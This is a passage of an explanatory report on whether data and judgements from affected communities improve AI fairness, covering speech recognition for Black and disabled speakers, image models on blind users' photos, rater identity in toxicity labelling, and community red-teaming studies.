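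More data clearly help when a model handles a language poorly. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports that further training on African languages raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, from 32.3 to 48.6 across 11 of those languages. Languages left out of the training data benefited little, so data from Yoruba speakers can't repair the model for speakers of a language that the developer never collected. The model's scores in English and French also fell by about 10% in relative terms, so somebody has to check whether the repair makes the model worse for other users.

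Early additions of dialect data can also bring large gains. In *DialectLLM* (2026), a model's accuracy at choosing suitable replies in dialect conversations rose from 47% after training on 1.2% of the available examples to 93% after training on 10%. However, the same automated system generated both the training and the test conversations, and real speakers are likely to vary more.

More data can reduce one kind of unfairness without reducing another. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) increased a training set from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs of images and text. One model's accuracy at identifying where photographs of household objects came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and differences in error between groups narrowed. The models' associations between gender and occupation did not improve, perhaps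 because the additional pairs contained the same stereotypes as the first 10 billion.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

In a well-known case from American health care, the developer had plenty of data but was predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. At the hospital studied, the algorithm automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

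The algorithm used insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include practical barriers to seeing a doctor, mistrust and discrimination. The cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

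Records from another million Black patients would have made the cost predictions more accurate but would not have fixed this problem. Splitting the error into noise, bias and variance would not have revealed the problem, because that method assumes the labels are correct. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on its own data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced cost with a target that combined cost and health. This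 reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without adding patients or inputs. The test used existing records, and the company had not yet put the change into use.

Human review had not solved the problem. Doctors could enrol patients with lower scores, but 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

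Patients who had put off treatment because of work or transport could still have told the developer that spending is a poor measure of need. They might also question the new target, since it relies partly on recorded diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

### What to check before asking for data

A developer can use its existing data and logs to investigate most causes of a system's failures. The people it asks for help could reasonably request the results before they help. Six causes are worth checking, and several can be present at once.

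- Missing examples are the likely cause if the group's learning curve is still falling at the right-hand end. Another test changes only the feature in question. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that language models lost accuracy when researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions in other dialects of English. On one exam-style test, accuracy in African American and Singaporean English was 7 to 20 points lower on questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English. Some of that drop would follow any rewording, since a question the model got right can only stay right or become wrong, so the test needs a neutral paraphrase for comparison.

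- Wrong labels can produce a system that scores well in the developer's tests while its users keep complaining. To find them, the developer can ask affected people and specialists to relabel a sample without seeing the original answers, and check whether disagreements cluster in one group. It should also compare the label with a separate measure of what it really wants to know, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness.

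- If the collection conditions are unlike real use, the system will do well on the collected examples and badly on examples from everyday service. The method that Shen and colleagues used on hospitals would help here too: train a model to tell the two sets apart, and worry if it succeeds easily. The remedy is data from the right setting, and more from the wrong one could make matters worse.

- A faulty decision rule leaves a trace in the logs, which will show that the system recognised the situation and then did the wrong thing. Waymo's account of cars that yielded to a school bus and then drove on fits this pattern. Engineers can replay the incident with the rule changed and everything else the same. If the fault disappears, they don't need new examples.

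- Human error is the likely cause if the system gave a sound answer, or asked a sensible question, and a person then got it wrong, as Waymo's remote worker did in January. The developer can check by comparing outcomes with and without the human step.

- A harmful purpose becomes apparent when the developer supposes that every output is correct and asks who would still be hurt. If the answer is the same people as before, greater accuracy won't protect them and could expose them to more harm. The developer can't settle this from its logs, so it has to ask the people concerned, before it asks them for recordings.

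## How much have speech and vision systems improved?

Training on recordings from people with speech disabilities has cut some systems' errors by a third to a half, even for speakers who weren't in the training data. There is less evidence of improvement for speakers of African American English, and even less for blind people's photographs, where researchers have mostly measured the problem rather than any improvement.

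### Black and white speakers since 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is now dated, but it shaped later work. It tested five commercial systems on speech from 73 Black and 42 white speakers and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Even the best system, Microsoft's, had error rates of 27% and 15%. Error rates exceeded 50%, a level at which a transcript may be useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'. Errors rose with the number of dialect features in a clip, and the researchers recommended training on more African American speech.

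Current systems make far fewer mistakes, but most of them still do worse for Black speakers. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had rates of 10.25% and 9.42%, a difference small enough to be chance. Whisper's error rates are more equal, but a Black user would still get better transcripts from Qwen.

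These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2020, because they come from people reading sentences aloud, who are easier to transcribe than people talking in an interview. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) also used interviews, with 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. It examined two features of the dialect: dropping the last consonant of a cluster ("tes'" for "test") and leaving out "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors that came with these features did not consistently decrease.

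Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, found much the same for other accents, mainly those of people who speak English as a second language. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets and compared standard American or British English with the accent that the systems transcribed worst. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight datasets. One likely reason is that developers seldom check for it. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' own technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

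An older experiment suggests that adding African American speech to the training data, rather than waiting for the next model, would help somewhat. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a recogniser fine-tuned on speech that a dialect classifier had selected. Its error rate on African American English fell by 7.7% in relative terms (for example, from 10% to about 9.2%), and its disparity with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. Because software chose the recordings, the experiment supports using the dialect in training but doesn't show what a community gains by volunteering its speech. Google and Howard University have since collected recordings directly from Black speakers in Project Elevate Black Voices.

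### Recordings from people with speech disabilities

Many people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or other conditions have dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. Until recently, researchers had very little recorded speech from people with dysarthria. The largest English collection suitable for standard tests had 22 hours from 16 people.

The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign set out to change that in 2023. A coalition including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft funds it. The university works with patient organisations to recruit adults who have Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or who have had a stroke. About 1,500 people had taken part by January 2025.

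The Speech Accessibility Project's first public contest used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. Teams could train and tune their systems on recordings from 424 of them, and the organisers kept the other 100 speakers for testing (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*). They scored only sentences that did not appear in the training data. The winning system had a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for Whisper large-v2, which the organisers ran as OpenAI released it.

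The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) describes this as a reduction from 18% to 8%, but the two scores belong to different models. *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the winning team started from Nvidia's Parakeet because it was already accurate. Some of the drop may come from that choice rather than from the recordings. Ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the unmodified Whisper, even with hundreds of hours of relevant speech to train on.

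Two later studies each tested a model before and after fine-tuning. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, fine-tuned Parakeet for their entry in the project's second contest, using about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people. On 41 new speakers, its character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, fell from 12.16% to 6.09%. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned Voxtral-Small, a model that takes both sound and text, on the project's recordings. They divided 437 speakers into five groups and tested each group on a version trained on the other four. Voxtral's word error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%.

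The recordings roughly halved the errors of both models, but repeated sentences may account for part of that. The project asks many contributors to read the same prompts, so a model can be tested on a new speaker reading a sentence that was in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated and new sentences separately, using a simpler version of their model and 124 new speakers. Fine-tuning cut the character error rate from 16.18% to 2.58% on sentences that had appeared in training, and from 9.89% to 6.42% on sentences that had not. The second result, a 35% reduction, is still a large gain and a better guide to how the system would handle what its users want to say.

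Even a fair error rate can be a poor guide to whether a transcript is useful. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone asking "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word out of five. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which counts as two errors but keeps the meaning. The contest therefore also scored meaning, on a scale fitted to human ratings, and the winner raised that score from 75.85% to 88.44%.

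### Would a newer model have done as well?

Google's Project Euphonia, an earlier collection of disordered speech, allows the best test of this question. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, took 1,158 hours of it from 1,246 speakers. They added these recordings to the training of two Google models, an older one with about 140 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a newer one with 2 billion. Neither the speakers nor the phrases in the test had appeared in training. These are the word error rates on the recordings that both models transcribed:

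| Model | Without Euphonia recordings | With Euphonia recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Older, smaller | 38.2% | 26.4% |
| Newer, larger | 28.8% | 17.5% |

Moving to the newer model reduced error by 9.4 percentage points. The recordings reduced it by 11.8 points on the older model and by nearly as much, 11.3 points, on the newer one. A company that only upgraded its model would have got less than half of the total improvement.

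The study did not test a version trained on an extra 1,158 hours of ordinary speech in place of the disordered speech, which would have been the strictest comparison. That version probably would not have worked as well. Adding the contributors' recordings cut errors by a third across the full test set of 199 people. The newer model's training already included about 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech, and about one per cent more of the same would be unlikely to have that effect.

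How heavily the developer weights such recordings also matters. At the best of five settings that Tobin and colleagues tried, the error rate for people with mild speech disorders fell from 10.7% to 7.3%. Accuracy on typical speech stayed the same, which removes one reason for leaving the recordings out. At the heaviest setting, the error rate for people with mild speech disorders rose from 10.7% to 15.1%.

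General progress in speech recognition has not made recordings from people with impaired speech redundant. Moure and colleagues tested 25 recent systems on the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings without fine-tuning. The best, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B from 2026, had a word error rate of 13.4%, one percentage point lower than the 14.4% of Whisper large-v3 from 2023. Fine-tuning lowered Voxtral's error rate by more than seven points. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2008 and 2023 the best error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech, compared with a factor of five for other speech.

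The choice of model still matters a lot, though. Moure and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma-4-E2B, and its error rate fell from 30.2% to 20.4%, but it was still worse than several systems that had received no special training.

An easier approach would be to tell the model about the speaker. Moure and colleagues gave ten models a written note of the speaker's diagnosis and, in some tests, a clinician's description of the voice. This made almost no difference or made the transcripts worse, except with one model that had not been treating the task as transcription and would have improved with almost any instruction. The two models the researchers checked did about as well with a different speaker's notes as with the right ones.

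People can also record themselves to train a personal model. In Tobin and colleagues' comparison, personal versions of the older model had an error rate of 11.3%, much lower than that of the newer model shared by all users. According to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), Project Euphonia has released free tools for this, including a phone app for recording phrases. But the people who would gain most may find recording hardest, since some conditions also affect stamina, literacy or the use of the hands. Their speech can also change, and then the model needs new recordings. The best argument for pooling contributions is that a shared model saves the next person this work.

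### Did the gains reach a product?

Microsoft used the recordings to improve its commercial Azure speech service and reported accuracy gains of 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025). It compared the new model with the one already in service and checked that recognition of typical speech had not worsened. At the time of the announcement, Microsoft was releasing the change to other businesses that build on Azure. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, who leads the project, said the improvement was the first such result he had heard of from a company.

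These are the company's own figures, and the announcement doesn't include error rates from before or after the improvement. Even with a 60% gain, the system could still be unusable for somebody with severe dysarthria.

*What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us about the future of speech* (Huang, 2026) reports that Zoom tested several commercial services, including its own and competitors', on the project's recordings. The results give a rough idea of how well products worked in July 2026. Zoom's service had a word error rate of 5.72%, compared with 11.99% and 12.93% for two Microsoft services and 21.68% for OpenAI's live transcription.

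Huang is Zoom's chief technology officer. The article does not say which recordings Zoom used or whether its model had trained on any of the project's speech. If it had, some of the test sentences or speakers may have been familiar. Zoom says it did no tuning for the benchmark, but that doesn't rule out training on the project's speech. Microsoft's scores are only slightly better than what Moure and colleagues got from the best unmodified model, although Microsoft has had the contributors' recordings for years. This gives some reason to doubt that Azure's users have seen errors fall by half, but the comparison is weak because the two tests may have used different recordings.

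Tobin and colleagues call their improved Google model production-level, meaning good enough to deploy, but do not report that Google deployed it. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues' live systems ran on ordinary processors. The delay was typically about 0.4 seconds before the first stable word, and half a second between the end of speech and the final text. The live systems' character error rates were about 8%, close to those of the team's slower systems.

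### Who the systems still mishear

Fine-tuning helps most with the speech that is hardest to recognise, but that speech still has the most errors afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech, then compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. The results below are character error rates for sentences that had not appeared in training.

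| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Other speakers' recordings removed two-fifths of the errors for the 26 people in the last group, but the repaired system still gets nearly one character in three wrong. Those people could fairly say that they still can't rely on it to take down a message. Nguyen and colleagues report that nobody has tested whether the remaining error rates are usable in practice.

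After fine-tuning, error rates were lowest for people with Parkinson's disease and ALS, at just under 5%. The rate was 7.0% for Down syndrome, 8.5% for cerebral palsy and 8.6% for stroke, though the stroke figure comes from four people. Moure and colleagues likewise found that the performance of unmodified systems fell most steeply as severity increased for people with cerebral palsy and Down syndrome.

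Part of the reason may be who contributed first. In the 2025 contest, people with Parkinson's disease supplied 73.4% of the training speech, because the project had begun by recruiting only them. But having more recordings from a group did not guarantee a bigger gain for that group. The top five systems cut the average error rate from 16.9% to 7.4% for people with ALS, and from 17.1% to 10.1% for people with Parkinson's disease. Perhaps training on speech from people with one condition helps systems recognize speech from people with another. Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that the people with ALS in the test happened to differ less from one another.

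The second contest uses a more balanced mix, and only 13 of the 193 speakers in its hidden tests have Parkinson's disease. Nguyen and colleagues' best entry had a word error rate of 11.69% on the first hidden test, compared with 21.53% for the contest's baseline. The 11.69% rate is higher than the previous year's 8.11%, but the organisers had used harder speech, so the difference does not mean the technology got worse. Results from the second hidden test were still unpublished when Nguyen and colleagues wrote their paper in November 2026.

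Averages can hide losses here, as they did in the hospital models. Several changes that Nguyen and colleagues tried made no difference overall but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers. A developer with a small test panel could easily miss this, since only one or two people on it may speak that way.

Other people have yet to benefit because the Speech Accessibility Project has not recorded them. In mid-2026 its website still listed adults who stutter and adults who are deaf or hard of hearing as groups the project would soon begin to recruit. All of its recordings are in English.

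### Photographs taken by blind people

A blind person photographing a tin of soup may cut off half the label or take the picture in the dark. Blind people may also photograph objects that sighted people seldom do, such as a white cane. Image models learn mostly from pictures on the web, where such photos are uncommon.

*ORBIT* (2021), by Daniela Massiceti and colleagues, is a dataset of 3,822 videos that blind and low-vision people made of 486 objects, using their own phones. The researchers wanted an object recogniser that each user could teach. For example, someone films their keys a few times, and the system then has to find those keys on a cluttered table. The test used people and objects that were absent from training, so it was as strict about new users as the speech contests were. The study compared ways of learning from the videos. It did not measure an existing product before and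 after it received them, so it gives no improvement figure to compare with those for speech.

The videos did help expose a fault in CLIP, a model that many other systems rely on. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 and trained it to match images with captions. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2024), Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 versions of the model and found that they were on average 15 percentage points less accurate on pictures taken by blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web.

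The researchers traced the gap to several weaknesses. CLIP was worse at recognising objects that disabled people use, and its accuracy fell when the lighting varied or when a description used words for how an object feels instead of how it looks. The researchers also searched the captions in three large training sets and found few mentions of disability. One set had about two billion image-text pairs, so collecting more data from the web had not supplied the missing examples.

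In some of the situations tested, as few as five example images were enough to reduce the gap. This is the closest the study comes to measuring a repair, and it's encouraging because five pictures are little to ask of someone. But learning to recognise one person's cane does not make a model better at reading badly lit labels. The 15-point gap was also measured on older models, so it should not be taken as the error of the assistants that blind people use at the end of 2026. Measuring that would need a new test on photographs taken by blind people.

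In 2025, Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who gave consent, were paid and can withdraw their pictures. Developers can use it to test whether a system finds faces, matches them or locates parts of the body equally well for different groups. In one of Sony's own tests, some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", which the researchers linked to a greater variety of hairstyles.

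FHIBE measures bias in a model, but the developer still has to fix the model. Any retraining would need other images so that FHIBE stays usable as a test.

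## What do affected people notice that other annotators and testers miss?

Developers rely on people to judge whether a post is abusive or a picture is demeaning, because they can't check the answer the way they can check a transcript against a recording. The answer depends partly on whom they ask. Members of the group that a remark is about are better placed to catch an insult phrased as a hint or a compliment. They also recognise harmless talk that outsiders mistake for abuse. Group members and outsiders agree on most material, though, and researchers have measured their disagreements far more often than they have used them to fix a product.

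### Labels from three pools of raters

Websites use a Google tool called Perspective to score how toxic comments are. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) cite research which found that Perspective was more likely to rate harmless tweets from drag queens as toxic than tweets from known white supremacists. To see whether the people labelling the training data might be part of the problem, they set up three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, two-thirds of which mentioned one of the two groups.

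On average, the rater pools differed very little. LGBTQ raters had about 4% higher odds than the control pool of calling a comment toxic, and African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool. The gap was widest for threats. African American raters had 40% higher odds than the control pool of calling a comment a threat, and LGBTQ raters had 22% higher odds. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult.

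The pools disagreed more about individual comments. On about one comment in eight, the average toxicity score from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of this is chance, because two panels of five from the same population would also differ sometimes. The study had no second control pool to measure how often that happens.

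Some of the disagreements have an obvious explanation. One commenter said a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Four of the five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, marked the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic. Both examples come from the 100 or so comments that divided the rater pools most, so they don't show how common such disagreements are.

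Goyal and colleagues also trained a model on each pool's labels and ran all three models on three public tests. The LGBTQ raters' model scored higher than the control model on two tests and lower on the third. The African American raters' model scored lower on those two and higher on the third, although on one test it was practically level with the control model. These results are hard to interpret because other people had labelled the tests, so a lower score might only mean that a pool disagreed with those people.

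The researchers learned more from checking how well each model separated harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" or "queer" from toxic sentences without those words. The LGBTQ raters' model did better than the control model on "queer" and "homosexual", and slightly better on "gay". The African American raters' model did worse than the control model on "gay" and "queer", so labels from one affected group can make a model worse for another.

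### Activists label abuse in India

Goyal and colleagues hired crowdworkers partly because activists are expensive and hard to recruit. Tattle, the Indian organisation with the list of slurs, recruited activists anyway. It was building Uli, a browser tool that hides abusive posts from its user, and wanted training data from people who knew the abuse first-hand. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how activists and researchers labelled 23,266 tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Twenty people started, and 16 stayed to the end. They had received online abuse themselves, or belonged to or worked with the communities that receive it. All but one, who asked for anonymity, are named as co-authors.

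The team first asked annotators whether a post was gendered abuse. When pairs of annotators compared answers, they found that they had imagined different speakers and targets. One person might read an insult with no reference to gender as ordinary rudeness, while another might picture a stranger sending it to a woman who had just spoken about politics. The team therefore split the question in two, asking whether the post was gendered abuse when directed at a person of marginalised gender, and whether it was gendered abuse when not directed at such a person.

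On 6,058 posts, about a quarter of the total, at least one annotator answered the two questions differently. A single yes-or-no label would have hidden that difference. It can still get lost when others reuse the data. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Arora and Prabhakar, 2024), which describes a contest based on the dataset, numbers the two questions in the opposite order from the original paper. A team that mixed up the two versions could train its model on answers to the wrong question.

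Even after training and discussion, the activists often disagreed. On the two questions about gendered abuse, their agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce) ranged from 0.26 to 0.49, depending on the language. On whether a post was explicit or aggressive, it was 0.35 in English and 0.72 in Tamil.

The better of two models trained on the activists' labels had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on the gendered-abuse questions. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.) The model did best in Tamil, the language in which the annotators agreed most. A model can evidently learn much of the activists' judgement. But no outsiders labelled the same tweets, so the study can't show what other annotators would have missed.

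### Do affected people see more harm?

In the largest recent comparison, outsiders saw abuse where members of the group being discussed saw none more often than the reverse. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 American raters to judge 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders were especially likely to mark posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ people as abusive when group members did not. With posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed abuse that Asian raters saw.

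Disabled people's ratings show the opposite. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments and classed 175 as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to score the comments from 1 to 10.

| Average toxicity score | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| 175 ableist comments | 7.07 | 6.01 |
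| 25 other comments | 2.55 | 2.44 |

The two groups scored the other comments almost identically, so the disabled raters weren't harsher about everything. The gap on ableist comments may be wider than it would be in ordinary posts, because the researchers had looked for remarks that disabled people had already called out.

Phutane and colleagues also had AI models from 2024 score the comments, and some of the largest differences from disabled raters' scores were on compliments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The models could also be too strict. Disabled raters gave an ableism score of 1.33 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while Anthropic's Claude gave it 6.6. A platform relying on Claude's score might have removed a post educating people about the slur.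 Those models are long out of date, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current models would score the comments.

Sometimes the disabled participants knew something that the models' responses left out. One comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude replied with a general point about misunderstanding disability, while a disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some vision. Anyone could look that up, but a rater who shares the commenter's mistaken belief has no reason to.

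The two studies probably found effects in opposite directions because their material differed. Language models wrote the posts in *ModelCitizens*, and most were harmless, so cautious outsiders had many chances to label harmless posts as harmful. The ableist comments came largely from real complaints. Affected people don't always want stricter moderation, and a developer that hires them expecting only more reports of harm may misjudge what they can contribute.

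### How a majority vote loses a judgement

Developers usually want one label per post, and the easiest way to get it is to take the majority answer. Suppose a platform asks ten people to label each post, seven general raters and three members of the group the post is about.

| Post | General raters who call it harmful | Affected raters who call it harmful | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backhanded compliment | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Acceptable, 6 votes to 4 |
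| A joke using a reclaimed slur | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 | Harmful, 6 votes to 4 |

A reclaimed slur is one that members of a group use among themselves without hostility. In both cases the three affected raters agree but are outvoted. To get the compliment labelled harmful, they need at least three of the seven general raters to vote with them. If each general rater has a one-in-five chance of seeing the problem, they will get those votes about 15% of the time.

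Hiring more people in the same proportions makes this worse. With 700 general raters and 300 affected ones, about 440 of the thousand would call the compliment harmful, and the majority would outvote them almost every time. A model trained on the majority labels would learn to let the compliment through and remove the joke. If the developer labeled its evaluation data by the same vote, the evaluation would count both decisions as correct.

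Suvarna and colleagues measured how much merging hurts performance. They fine-tuned copies of a small Meta model on labels from different raters, then tested each copy on 669 other posts, using the affected group's labels as the right answers.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders only | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Affected group only | 75.2% |

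The last two rows differ by about two posts, so merging did almost no harm here, probably because half of the raters belonged to the affected group. A platform that hires without regard to identity would have far fewer of them. Outsiders' labels provided nearly three-quarters of the total improvement. For much of this work, a developer may not need affected people, and could save their time for the posts on which their judgement is likely to differ from outsiders'.

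### Ways to keep the judgements separate

The simplest precaution is to store every rater's answer with the group the rater belongs to. In the example, the platform would record that 14% of general raters and 100% of affected raters objected to the compliment. Arora and colleagues released their labels in this form, one per annotator, with the names removed. They still used a majority vote to test their own models, and they list this as a problem to work on. Goyal and colleagues also published all 382,500 of their individual ratings.

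A developer can then train a model to predict each group's answer separately. For the compliment, it would predict that most outsiders see no problem but most members of the group object. The platform still has to decide whether to remove the post. If it removed every post that either group dislikes, it would catch the compliment but also take down the joke with the reclaimed slur. Suvarna and colleagues roughly recommend following the affected group's answer, which would get both right, at least by that group's own standard.

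Goyal and colleagues suggest using specialised raters for comments that mention an identity. That would save effort, but an insult doesn't have to name its target. A post can tell a wheelchair user to try harder without mentioning disability, and a filter that looks for identity terms would send it to the general raters.

Another approach is to have raters explain their scores. In the survey for *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), a study of ableist comments, raters give two scores and then explain why, writing for a reader unfamiliar with ableism. In the example, one good explanation might change several of the general raters' minds. Explanations also help the developer tell whether a rater found something new or misread the instructions.

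People can also make the decision for themselves. Uli runs in the user's browser, and the activists whom Tattle consulted said they wouldn't mind if it hid too much of some kinds of speech, such as hate speech. A mistake hides a post only from the person who chose to use the tool. If a platform applied the same strict standard to everyone, it would silence the people who wrote the posts, including some members of the group it was trying to protect.

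### Testing a chatbot for stereotypes

In red-teaming, affected people could try to make the system fail, or they could judge whether it did. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested these two roles separately. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot, trying in each to make it break a particular rule. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group by race, gender or both. Members of that group held half of these conversations, and outsiders held the rest.

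Testers who belonged to the targeted group made the chatbot fail about as often as other testers did, and the difference was not significant. Members may still have known more of the stereotypes that real abusers use, as the researchers had expected. Because the instructions told every tester whom to target, the experiment couldn't show whether members would have thought of problems that outsiders wouldn't have looked for.

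Identity did matter when people judged the results. Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The outsiders' figure is uncertain because the paper gives it as 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The 39% fits better with outsiders' separate rates for hate speech and stereotypes, which were both 41%. Members found violations in 50% of hate speech cases, a statistically significant difference from outsiders, and in 44% of stereotype cases, a difference that could be chance.

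The raters' comments suggest reasons for the gap. Group members more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders were more likely to accept an answer because it came with a disclaimer. But outsiders more often faulted the chatbot for failing to challenge something offensive the user had said. A developer that replaced all its outside raters with group members might lose some of those reports.

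When two raters' judgements differed widely, a third rater read their reasons and gave another judgement, and the researchers kept all three. Some disputes were about the rules, such as whether a story with a prejudiced character promotes prejudice. No choice of raters can settle that, so the developer has to write a clearer rule.

The project also found that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, even though it was not significantly more likely to produce stereotypes or hate about one race than another, or about one gender than another. A simpler test would have missed this pattern. The researchers could see it because they had assigned combinations of race and gender in advance and collected enough conversations about each. The finding came mostly from the design of the instructions, which a developer could copy with any group of testers.

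### Image failures in Ghana, Nigeria and India

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) left the choice of subject much more open. They worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, and mostly avoided capitals and the largest cities, whose residents are easier for researchers to reach. The students first attended workshops on AI safety and talked about what would cause offence locally. More than 500 of them then typed descriptions into image generators and submitted 26,139 pictures they considered harmful, with reasons.

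Someone who didn't know the place would miss many of the failures. A request for Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, produced scenes from Holi, a festival in which people throw coloured powder. The goddess Saraswati appeared with a guitar instead of her veena, a traditional string instrument. In Karnataka, a student who asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect expected to see a child touching an elder's feet but got a handshake. In Ghana, a request for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery produced a white man operating on a sheep. The Ewe are an ethnic group, but the model had evidently processed the name as "ewe", a female sheep.

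A tester in California could see that the last picture was wrong, but would probably never have asked for it. STAR's design couldn't measure what people contribute by choosing what to ask for, because its testers didn't choose the group.

Other pictures repeated stereotypes within a country. The prompt "Bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies, and prompts for religious Indians produced only Hindus. Ordinary streets, homes and schools looked poor and dirty, sometimes even when the prompt implied wealth.

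The researchers compared the students' collection with Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online contest with the same submission form and 3,025 submissions. An estimated 57% of its participants were in North America. Only 83 descriptions appeared in both collections. However, a language model found references to particular cultures in 74% of the contest's descriptions and only 58% of the students'. The contest's references focused more on art, while the students' covered more of daily life, including food, places and rituals.

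The two projects also differed in more than the participants' identity. The students had training, pay and supervisors who checked their work. The research team gave weekly feedback, asking for descriptions drawn from local life and discouraging repetitive ones. North American volunteers with the same support might also have found more varied failures, though surely not the same ones.

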